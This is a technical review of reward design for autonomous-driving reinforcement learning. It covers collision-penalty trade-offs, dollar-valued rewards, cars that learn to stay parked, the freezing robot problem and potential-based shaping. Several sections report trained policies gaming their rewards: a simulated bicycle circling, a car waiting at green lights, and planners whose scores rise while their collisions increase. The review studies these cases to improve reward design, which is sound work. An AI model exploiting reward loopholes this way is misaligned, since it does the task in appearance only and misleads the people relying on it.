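A penalty of 72 million may keep a car from ever learning to drive, as Knox and colleagues discuss. But raising the collision weight from 10 to 200, as Chen's group did between 2019 and 2020, still leaves it far below that figure.

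### How much depends on the assumptions

The method's biggest weakness is the value it assigns to a parked car. Both indifference points depend on treating the time limit as the end of the drive. If Isele's 60-second limit replaces the 20-second one and nothing else changes, the parked car's return falls from −1 to −3, and the required distance per collision falls from 0.11 km to 0.05 km. A longer limit lowers the return for parking, which makes more frequent collisions acceptable.

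The two-minute limit in LeTS-Drive was not really part of the task. Cai's team stopped runs that reached it for practical reasons and did not use them to update the value estimates. A ten-minute limit would reduce the required distance from 1.02 km to 0.14 km. With a limit longer than about 39 minutes, the parked car would score worse than the crash.

The baseline also differs between rewards. Min's task takes place on a highway where stopping would be dangerous, so Knox and colleagues assumed that the car could be left undeployed, for a return of 0. If the same option existed for Isele's reward, the required distance would rise to 0.26 km. For LeTS-Drive, it would be better never to deploy the car, because even a perfect drive has a negative return. The main finding would still hold, because all seven rewards that failed the test give the crash a positive return and so would rank it above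 not deploying the car.

Toromanoff's reward depends on a termination condition in the opposite way, because it gives a stationary car positive reward. Knox and colleagues assumed that the episode would end after 10 seconds of standing still. Without that rule, after four minutes the parked car would have accumulated more reward than the car that crashes. Some reward functions favour standing still more directly. For example, Delavari and colleagues list a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car receives in full.

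Leaving out discounting matters less for these comparisons. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the CARLA crash is worth about 160 points instead of 501, which is still well above 0. Isele's reward requires 0.14 km per collision instead of 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues assumed a path length of 1 km when a paper did not give enough information, and if the returns stay the same, a longer assumed path raises the required distance per collision. Human crash rates also cover all kinds of road, while Isele's reward covers only intersections, where a kilometre contains far more conflicts than on a highway. The human figures leave out collisions that nobody reports to the police, whereas a simulator can register every contact. Correcting for all this would narrow the gap, but the corrections would have to account for a factor of about 18,000 to bring Isele's reward level with the drunk teenager.

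The rewards in the sample also date from 2020 or earlier, and some published since then set very different exchange rates.

### Penalties that ignore severity

A single figure for kilometres per collision treats all collisions as equal, and so do many rewards. Isele's reward deducts 10 points for any collision, whether a scrape or a fatal crash. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains a car in CARLA, uses a count of new collision events in its reward.

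A flat collision penalty works badly when a collision has become unavoidable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which can't stop in time but could slow to 20 km/h before impact. The penalty is the same at both speeds, so braking doesn't reduce it, and braking lowers the total reward if another term rewards speed.

LeTS-Drive's penalty avoids this by growing with the square of the speed, as kinetic energy does. It is about 193,000 points at 50 km/h and 31,000 at 20 km/h, so braking from 50 to 20 km/h before impact reduces the penalty by 162,000 points. LeTS-Drive's indifference point therefore depends on the assumed impact speed. The published 1.02 km applies to a collision at less than 5 km/h. At 36 km/h, with the other assumptions unchanged, the indifference point would be about 45 km per collision, which is much stricter but still far below the human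 figures.

The severity of a collision depends on what the car hits as well as its speed. According to Knox and colleagues, LeTS-Drive deducts the same amount for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a static obstacle. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting pedestrians or vehicles and 50 for anything else, so it penalises running someone over as heavily as a minor collision with another vehicle. The penalty in the 2017 CARLA reward increases with damage, but its weight is too small for this to matter.

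Public safety statistics have a similar problem. California requires companies to report every collision of a self-driving car, and people use the reports to calculate miles per collision, which doesn't show how severe the collisions were. Knox and colleagues note that miles per fatality removes this ambiguity, though it still measures only distance and one kind of event.

### Money as the common unit

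Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, which would set the exchange rate between collisions and progress outside the training process. The reward would equal the change in expected net profit that a drive causes, summed over everyone it affects. It would value outcomes without a market price at what people are willing to pay for them.

The largest price would be the value of a statistical life. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) explains that this value measures what people will pay to reduce a risk of death, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The guidance gives $14.2 million as the current US figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The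 figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects higher prices and real incomes.

Government economists already add up lives and minutes in this way. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for road and freight grant applicants, uses the example of a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and where seven people have died in ten years. It values time at $21.80 per person per hour, with 1.52 people per car, and a life at $13.7 million, the figure for 2024. Each year, the delays cost $403,155 and the deaths cost $9.59 million.

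A driving reward could use the same prices. An hour of delay for an average car costs about $33. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for one kilometre adds 18 seconds, which costs 17 cents, so slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing someone by more than 1 in 83 million. Because it would also save on injuries and repairs, an even smaller reduction would justify it.

Converting penalties to dollars also makes existing rewards easier to judge. Isele's reward gives a collision the same penalty as 220 seconds of waiting, or about $2 at these rates. LeTS-Drive's reward gives hitting a pedestrian at 36 km/h the same penalty as 28 hours of delay, or $925. Few designers would have chosen those amounts if they had had to state them in dollars.

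Expressing the reward in money also accounts for severity, because USDOT publishes separate values for different levels of injury. Since these values don't come from the training runs, a team has less opportunity to adjust them until its algorithm performs well.

But official prices are political decisions and can change quickly. In May 2025, USDOT removed its values for carbon dioxide emissions, following an executive order. A reward based on the official list would have included a cost for these emissions before that date and none afterwards. The value of a life is open to dispute too. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that had valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, and returned to a single value for all ages. A carmaker using such prices would have to decide whether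 to penalise hitting a child twice as much as hitting an adult.

Adding up costs over everyone also ignores who bears them. People who state what they would pay for their own safety are weighing their own money against their own risk. A car that speeds up saves its passengers time but puts part of the risk on pedestrians, who have not agreed to the trade. Because the value of a statistical life rises with income, a company that used local values could also end up with cars that take more risks in poorer countries.

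Some outcomes are hard to price. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger who is frightened because the car brakes safely but later than expected. A survey could ask what people would pay to avoid this, but they are wary of bias in self-reports and suggest it may be better to observe whether passengers use the service again. Simulated collisions are also hard to price, because simulators output contacts and impulses, and someone has to estimate how often an impact of a given force injures or kills.

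Discounting during training can also shrink the prices a reward assigns to future outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a death priced at $14.2 million counts for only about $34,000 when it is a minute away.

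## Large collision penalties and cars that will not move

A collision penalty as large as that required for human-level safety can stop a car from learning to drive. Early in training the policy crashes often, so staying parked earns more reward than any driving it has tried, and a parked car gets no experience from which to learn to drive. Penalizing the car for standing still gets it moving, but can give a long wait a larger total penalty than a crash.

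### How training settles on standing still

Under Isele's intersection reward, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Suppose an early policy gets across half the time. Each attempt is then worth, on average,

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−10.1) = −4.65

Waiting earns a higher return until the policy succeeds on more than 83.5 per cent of its attempts, so training makes the car set off less and less often. Once it attempts only one crossing in a hundred, 10,000 runs contain just 100 attempts, and half of those end in crashes that make attempts rarer still. The policy then makes too few attempts to learn to succeed 83.5 per cent of the time. It is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return although a very different policy would do much better.

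Isele's penalty of 10 is therefore too small as a safety standard, since it accepts one crash in about six crossings, and too large for a beginner. The same returns give the largest penalty at which driving still beats waiting:

| Share of crossings completed | Largest penalty at which driving beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 83.5% | 10 |
| 99% | 179 |
| 99.9% | about 1,800 |
| All but 1 in 40 million | 72 million |

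The last row gives the penalty for the human-level target of 800,000 km per collision. With that penalty, a policy that crashes once in a thousand crossings would average a reward of about −72,000 per attempt, so it would score higher by not moving.

A large collision penalty can leave a car stuck, but does not always do so. Isele's policies learned to cross despite the penalty of 10, and the 50 per cent starting point is only an assumption. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, explain how cars can get stuck in a simulator that gives them nine seconds to reach a target. A car gains 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for each collision or contact with the road edge. The episode continues after a crash, so a car that makes three contacts loses 2.25 points, more than it gains by arriving.

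A car that steers at random hits things far more often than it reaches the target. The value function, the network's estimate of expected return, can then become too low, and training can suppress the actions that preceded the penalties, such as accelerating, so that the cars learn to stay on the road by not moving.

Other penalties can have the same effect. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* warns that if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large, the car waits for the episode to end. The paper's reward deducts only 1 point for leaving the lane and subtracts 0.1 at every step to keep the car moving.

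### Experiments with different penalties

There is little direct evidence on how large a penalty is too large, because most experiments change several parts of the reward at once. *DriveVLM-RL* retrained policies on a dozen rewards in one CARLA town with cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, using three random seeds for each. Three of the results, measured at the end of training, were:

| Reward | Distance per episode | Average speed | Collision rate per episode |
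|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 14 m | 15.2 km/h | 8.3% |
| Weighted sum of speed, collisions, lane position and steering | 561 m | 25.1 km/h | 29.3% |
| *DriveVLM-RL*'s own reward | 1,347 m | 23.1 km/h | 19.0% |

The policy trained with only a collision penalty had the fewest collisions per episode, but it had 131 per kilometre, compared with 2.7 for the weighted sum. *DriveVLM-RL* describes the policy as nearly stationary and attributes this to the sparse penalty. The size of the penalty can't be the cause, because a parked car gets 0 and no drive can get more, whether a collision subtracts 1 point or 1,000. Standing still is optimal under this reward, so better training would not help.

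The average speed of 15.2 km/h also fits poorly with a stationary car, since a car at that speed covers 14 metres in about three seconds. Episodes ended when a car strayed more than 3 metres from the lane centre, and this reward did not penalise that. Some cars may have avoided the risk of a collision by driving off the road.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) changed one reward weight at a time for a car that has to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. The standard weights were 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for auxiliary terms that help stabilize the car. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Halving the progress weight also lowered it, and halving the auxiliary weight lowered it the most. However, a lower success rate alone doesn't show that the car became too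 cautious, and already tuned weights tend to perform better than nearby values.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether a collision ends the episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm reaches for a target among pillars. By default, it loses 0.2 points for each step it spends inside a pillar. It also loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, so it keeps losing points if it stops short of the target.

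In the final design, the arm can pass through a pillar and carry on, but in preliminary runs a collision ended the episode. A policy trained in those runs without the paper's additional safety term ended up colliding every time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but the policy may have been responding to the reward. If a collision deducted only 0.2 points in those runs too, the policy could stop the deductions for distance by colliding and taking a small penalty.

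### When a crash costs less than waiting

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that on a blocked road, the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the penalty for hitting the obstacle, so the car may choose to crash.

Suppose a lorry has broken down and a car trained on Chen's 2019 reward has stopped right behind it. The car loses 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds, so it loses 50 points if it waits for the full 50-second time limit. Rolling into the lorry loses 10 points and ends the episode. Crashing scores better if the road would not clear and the wait would last more than 10 seconds. At the discount rate Chen's team used, the loss from waiting the full 50 seconds shrinks to about 29 points, still nearly three times the loss from crashing. Leaving the lane also ends the episode and loses only 1 point, so a car with room to swerve off its route would do even better.

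If the lorry were likely to move soon, waiting would score higher, because driving earns about 49 points per second. The danger is greatest when the obstruction is permanent or the policy can't predict how long it will last.

The break-even wait varies widely between rewards. These figures leave out discounting and assume that the road never clears:

| Reward | Collision penalty | Cost of waiting per second | Wait that costs as much as a crash |
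|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2020 | 50 | about 10 | 5 s |
| Chen, 2019 | 10 | 1 | 10 s |
| Isele, 2018 | 10 | 0.05 | 200 s |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019, at almost zero speed | 500 | 1 | 500 s |

The waiting penalty for Wang's reward is calculated from Knox and colleagues' estimate of the return for a parked car, which assumes a desired speed of 60 km/h throughout. Isele's time limits of 20 and 60 seconds end the episode long before waiting becomes worse than crashing.

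Time limits can also make a collision the smaller penalty. The reward in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 points when a car takes too long to make progress and 1 + v points for a collision at v metres per second, so a crash below 9 metres per second (32 km/h) loses fewer points than running out of time. The reward also deducts at least 20 points for straying more than 3.5 metres sideways. A car about to hit someone at 50 km/h would therefore lose about 15 points for the collision, but at least 20 for swerving that far to avoid it.

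### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle may also stand still because its planner does not account for other people's willingness to make room. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Such a planner predicts where each pedestrian will go and then looks for a way between them. Many researchers blamed uncertainty, because a simple forecast becomes vaguer with every step ahead until people might be anywhere on the floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect forecasts would not solve the problem. The planner chooses the robot's path f_R to minimize the expected cost

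J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df

Here f₁ to fₙ are the pedestrians' paths, z is the observations so far, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. With a perfect forecast, p assigns all probability to a single set of pedestrian paths, and J is the cost of the robot's path between them. Each extra pedestrian takes up more of a fixed area, so the lowest possible cost keeps rising.

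The flaw is that p, the planner's prediction of how people will move, does not depend on f_R, the robot's own path. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder will usually step apart for someone coming towards them, but this planner assumes they won't make room for the robot.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the pedestrians together:

p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) ⋯ p(fₙ | zₙ)

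The term ψ is the product, over every pair of agents at every moment, of the factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two agents, h is how close walking people normally come to each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 0 when two agents would overlap and close to 1 when they are far apart. This makes the most probable combination of paths one in which everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path in that combination. If someone does not give way, new observations outweigh the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejected a model in which people always yield to the robot because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive.

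He tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the most developed cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution also led to a collision in one run, when the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

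*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the problem begins well before a robot stops completely, and gives the example of an automated car creeping across an intersection. It cites a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although freezing appeared only at 0.55. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still names planning without a model of interaction as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

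Lowering the collision penalty would be the wrong remedy for this kind of freezing. The robot would move because the penalty for hitting people was smaller, when it should move because people will make room. Modelling that cooperation, however, does little for an untrained policy that keeps hitting kerbs and parked cars. Clearing the road should help to distinguish the two problems, since a planner frozen by a crowd would start moving, while a policy that had learned to park might well stay where it was.

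A trained policy can suffer from both problems. If the other vehicles in the simulator only repeat recorded movements, they never make room for the car, and the policy cannot learn that real drivers would. Simulating traffic that reacts to the car fixes this.

### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the policy improves. They say the true reward must not depend on how well the current policy drives, so they fix it at a risk tolerance that would be acceptable on real roads and treat the lower early weights as temporary reward shaping. The true reward therefore still specifies the task, even though the penalty for the same crash rises from 3 points early in training to millions later. Once the weight reaches its true value, the shaping is gone and the best policy is again the one the true reward defines. They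 also recommend reporting returns both with and without shaping.

This answers the objection about the specification but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. With Isele's returns, a policy that completes 95 per cent of its crossings does better than parking only if the collision penalty is no more than 35 points. If the schedule has already raised the penalty to 179, parking is again the better choice. The penalty should therefore depend on the measured success rate, not the number of training steps. This requires much more simulation near the human-level target, because measuring a rate of one crash in 40 million crossings takes hundreds of millions of simulated crossings.

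Knox and colleagues did not test their proposal. The closest recent evidence comes from *CORAL*, in which Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a car in CARLA in five stages. As the routes grew longer and the constraints tighter, the reward weights shifted away from progress and towards route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The final policy reached its goal in all 20 test episodes at the hardest stage. Removing both the difficulty schedule and the reward-weight schedule reduced success to 55 per cent, and removing either one alone also lowered it.

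The experiment supports changing the weights during training, but it does not isolate the effect of the collision penalty, which CORAL applies separately from the weighted terms. Saleem and Kim mention an earlier system, CuRLA, that comes closer to the proposal because it adds a collision penalty partway through training.

### Starting policies, exploration and penalties for stopping

A policy that can already drive may never learn to stay still. Under Isele's reward, a policy that starts with a 90 per cent success rate gains more by crossing than by waiting, so it keeps practising. *MindDrive* (2025) first used imitation to train a driving system built on a language model, then trained it further with penalties for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and leaving the road or route. The second phase raised its driving score by 2.19 points and its success rate by 5.79 percentage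 points. Lu and colleagues combined imitation with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and also produced a policy that drove. Neither result shows how large the penalties can be before a good starting policy stops moving.

Cornelisse and colleagues recommend that cars trained from scratch explore enough at random to reach their targets early in training. Their cars were trained with the 0.75-point penalties and still reached 99.8 per cent of their targets in 10,000 unseen scenes, with collisions and road-edge contacts below 0.8 per cent combined.

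They also describe the alternative of removing a car when it crashes and deducting nothing. Value estimates then can't become too low, and the policy can learn from its first accidental arrivals, provided that targets are close enough to reach by accident. This makes sense only as a way to begin training. It would be a terrible safety standard, because a crash and a parked car both score 0, so a drive with a 99 per cent chance of crashing would have a higher expected score than staying parked.

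Penalties for needless stopping directly discourage the car from staying parked. Saleem and Kim's reward needs one because it gives points for being centred in the lane and facing the right way, even at a standstill. When Jaeger and colleagues used larger batches, a similar reward contributed to their policy learning not to drive. CORAL starts a timer when the car's speed drops below 0.6 metres per second. After a grace period of 1.75 seconds, or 1.25 in the last two stages, the penalty grows steadily and reaches 1 point per step after another 4 seconds. At 20 steps per second, that is 20 points per second before weighting.

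The penalty switches off when the car is waiting at a red light, but Saleem and Kim describe no exemption for a pedestrian, a queue or a blocked lane. A car that stops for someone on a crossing would start losing points within two seconds, which again gives it an incentive to keep driving. Their tests can't show whether the policy learned to keep driving in these cases, because the benchmark was static and the car drove just as well without its lidar readings of nearby obstacles.

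## Rewards for driving style and the loopholes they open

CORAL gives points for staying centred in the lane, which is a habit of good drivers but not a reason to take a trip. Outcome rewards score what people want from a drive, such as arriving, not hurting anyone or using little fuel. Habit rewards score behaviour that usually leads to those outcomes, such as keeping to the lane centre, changing lanes rarely, overtaking or holding a target speed. Habit rewards can help a policy learn, but a policy can also collect them without achieving the outcomes.

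Knox and colleagues found habit rewards in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed. Four papers had none and two were debatable. One of the debatable rewards is for driving in the right-hand lane when it is free, which some US states require by law and others do not.

Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined in detail. None of the eight separated the habit terms from the true reward, which defines the task, or discussed whether the habit terms could change which policy is best. Two acknowledged reward shaping, and only one of those described an unwanted effect.

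### What a habit term costs

Outcome terms also conflict with each other. A car may have to burn extra fuel to avoid a crash, but people would accept that trade-off if both terms have the right weights. With a habit term, a policy can raise its return while doing worse on every outcome people care about.

Min's 2019 highway reward deducts 0.25 points for changing lanes. If a lorry in the next lane starts to weave, the car could move one lane further away. A collision would lose the car 10 points plus up to 100 points of discounted future reward, so moving over raises the expected reward only if it lowers the collision risk by more than about 1 in 440. A careful driver would move over for a much smaller reduction in risk.

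The same reward gives 0.5 points for overtaking. Pulling out and back in takes two lane changes, whose penalties cancel the bonus exactly, so a car keeps some of it only by staying in the outer lane. A car could also try to collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and passing the same vehicle again. The speed term prevents this, because slowing from 80 to 70 km/h loses 0.25 points per frame, which cancels the bonus in two frames.

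Penalties for leaving the lane centre can be larger. Under Toromanoff's 2020 reward, a car that moves one metre off its path for three seconds to give a cyclist more room loses about 6.5 points after discounting. It loses at most about 101 points for a crash, so moving over is worthwhile under this reward only if it lowers the crash risk by at least six percentage points.

Even a tiny penalty on driving style can matter. Huegle and colleagues' 2019 reward, which Knox and colleagues reproduce, deducts 0.01 points for a lane change, the same as driving 1 per cent off the desired speed for one two-second step. That is too small to stop a useful overtake, but the reward has no term for the space around other vehicles, so moving over to give someone room loses 0.01 points and gains nothing. Some designers do reward distance from other vehicles. Keeping that distance is also a driving habit, though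 it is a proxy for crash risk as well.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward, where γ is the discount factor used in training. A natural potential for driving is minus the remaining distance to the goal.

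Suppose the goal is 300 metres away in a straight line, and the designer pays 1 point for every metre the car gets closer but deducts nothing when it moves away. If the car drives in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings it 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back. With γ = 1, the two ways of rewarding progress compare as follows:

| Drive | No charge for retreat | Potential-based |
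|---|---|---|
| Half a lap towards the goal | 60 | 60 |
| Half a lap away from it | 0 | −60 |
| One full lap | 60 | 0 |
| Ten laps | 600 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 300 | 300 |

Without a penalty for moving away from the goal, six laps earn more reward than reaching it. Discounting can hide this loophole. If the car covers one metre per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, driving straight to the goal scores about 95 points and endless circling scores at most about half that. At γ = 0.999, circling scores higher again, with more than 300 points against 259 for driving straight to the goal.

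The potential form works because almost everything cancels when the shaping rewards are added up over a drive of T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the starting state alone, so it adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, add that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal.

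When γ is below 1, single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers only their discounted sum. In the example with γ = 0.99, a car that stands still 300 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−300) + 300 = 3 points per step. If it stands there forever, its discounted shaping rewards total 300, the same as if it drove to the goal, so the true reward has to make arriving better than parking.

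Ng and colleagues also proved that, without this form, any extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Some of these rewards are riskier than others. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, although it may still change which drive scores higher, whereas a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes.

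A designer could reward lane centring through potential-based shaping, using a potential that falls with distance from the lane centre. Without discounting, a car that moved out for a cyclist would lose points as it left the centre and regain them as it returned, however long it stayed out.

### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The guarantee requires the γ in the shaping formula to match the one used in training, and the potential to be zero at every end state. If γ is 1, every policy must also reach an end state eventually. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of why end potentials must be zero, with one goal worth 100 points and another worth nothing. If the valuable goal has a potential of 10 and the worthless one 1,000, an agent scores more by going to the worthless goal.

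Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return. For a 15-second scene at ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, this term is 22 per cent of the final potential, or 66 points for a car with 300 metres left.

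The 2017 CARLA reward penalises the car for moving onto the sidewalk but refunds the penalty when it leaves. With γ = 0.99, ten seconds on the sidewalk therefore lowers the discounted return by only 1.27 points, about as much as the car gains by driving 1.27 metres. The penalty's form is similar to one that leaves the best policy unchanged. That form suits rewards meant as hints, but a penalty has to be able to change the best policy.

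For the same reason, shaping can't repair a faulty true reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on rewards for medical treatment, notes that the guarantee is useful only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Adding potential-based shaping to Isele's intersection reward would shift the returns for crossing, crashing and waiting by the same amount, so the reward would still make one crash in about six crossings acceptable.

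The theorem also concerns the best policy, which may differ from the policy that training finds. In the example with γ = 0.99, these are the shaping rewards for a single step:

| Situation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 300 m from the goal, drive 1 m closer | 3.99 |
| 300 m from the goal, stand still | 3.00 |
| 300 m from the goal, reverse 1 m | 2.01 |
| 150 m from the goal, drive 1 m closer | 2.49 |
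| 150 m from the goal, crash and end the episode | 150 |

The crash earns so much because the potential jumps from −150 to zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) derives the same pattern for a grid world with lava. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. The discounted shaping total is the same whether an episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the true reward separates the two outcomes. While its estimates of long-term return are still poor, an agent may learn from the immediate shaping reward first.

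Reversing also earns positive reward in the table, though less than going forward. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some steps the wrong sign. Adding 300 to the potential, so that it starts at zero and rises, gives different steps the wrong sign instead. With 100 metres left, driving one metre closer would then earn −1.01 points.

The effect of the wrong sign depends on the learner's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, equal to each state's true value. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0.01 converged quickly.

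Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates, provided the learner stores a separate value for each state and action. This fits with Knox and colleagues, who cite a textbook recommendation to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or value estimates rather than into the reward. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that the equivalence extends to neural networks, which driving policies use.

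### Circling, centring and waiting

The best-known loophole of this kind comes from a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

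Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Every ordinary step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back gains 1 point, so without discounting an agent can beat any finite reward by going back and forth for long enough. Deducting another 3 points for the step back turns the gain into a loss of 2.

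Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into two loopholes in a rally game, the second created by their repair of the first. They began with an earlier reward that depended on the car's speed v and the angle α between its heading and the road. It did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road. They then subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

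R = v(cos α − d)

The car stopped relying on the rail but stayed near the middle, even in bends where a racing driver would cut to the inside. Under the reward formula, a car pointing along the road at d = 0.5 earns half as much as a car in the middle at the same speed, so a car cutting the corner at that distance would have to go twice as fast to earn the same reward. Jaritz and colleagues also blame the network's lack of anticipation, so the reward may not be the only cause.

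They tested two alternatives that account for road width. One deducts nothing until the car is more than half a road width from the middle, which removes the incentive to stay centred but still discourages leaving the road. None of these rewards penalized collisions directly. The trained car hit objects 5.44 times per kilometre, and the rate had fallen during training only because collisions slowed the car down.

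In the third case, some policies trained with the Roach reward learned to wait at green lights. Jaeger and colleagues point to the target-speed term, which rewards standing still at red lights, and to CARLA's long reds and short greens. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and standing still earns the full speed reward on red and nothing on green, a car that never moves earns 86 per cent of the maximum speed reward with no risk of a crash. An early policy that drives too slowly or crashes often may earn less than this if it sets off. Penalties for running the light can also have loopholes, such as passing it in the oncoming lane.

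A reward for distance along the route stops accumulating once the car arrives, but a target-speed reward accumulates for as long as the episode lasts. A target-speed reward also limits how well the car can drive, because hand-written rules set the target. Jaeger and colleagues note that Roach's rules sometimes give higher rewards to worse states, so a policy that finds a better speed than the rules set can receive less reward.

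### Scoring the plan instead of the drive

Many planners output a path for the next few seconds, but the car drives only the first part before the planner outputs a new one. In 2026, several groups fine-tuned such planners with rewards that score the whole path. This saves compute because it doesn't require simulating what the cameras would see after each decision.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, describe a common procedure. The planner produces a group of candidate plans for one recorded scene, and a scoring program gives each plan a reward R. Training then makes a plan more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the group's average:

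A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The reward is often the NAVSIM score. This is a weighted average of progress (with a weight of 5/12), time-to-collision and comfort, multiplied by factors for collisions and for staying on the road.

When Ye and colleagues trained a planner directly on this score, progress rose first, but so did collisions and departures from the road. The overall score fell below that of the original planner before safety began to recover. Since the score was the main reward, the early decline was at least partly a failure of optimisation.

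They therefore trained for progress first and then switched to a reward for safety and for finishing near the human driver's endpoint. Compared with the planner's original training, this raised the overall score from 90.2 to 91.8. Progress rose from 83.7 to 88.9, above the human drivers' 87.5, while the scores for collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision all fell slightly. The weights in the overall score allow this trade because, if a collision makes the score zero, this gain in progress offsets one additional collision in about every 43 scenes.

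A plan can also score well and still lead to bad driving. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle and city, using 13.2 kilometres of downtown driving. They tested it in 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner's plans failed there. A generative model produced the camera images in response to the car's movements, the planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds, and other road users repeated their recorded movements. The main results from November 2026 were:

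| Training | Plan score | Success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Imitation of local human driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for the plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for the simulated drive | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
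| Imitation, then Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The planner with the best plan score had the lowest success rate. The rise in collisions from 7.8 to 12.2 per cent was only about four more events out of 90. But the plan reward worsened results much more when Zhu and colleagues applied it to the original planner without the imitation stage. Success fell from 82.2 to 62.6 per cent, and collisions rose from 4.4 to 24.8 per cent.

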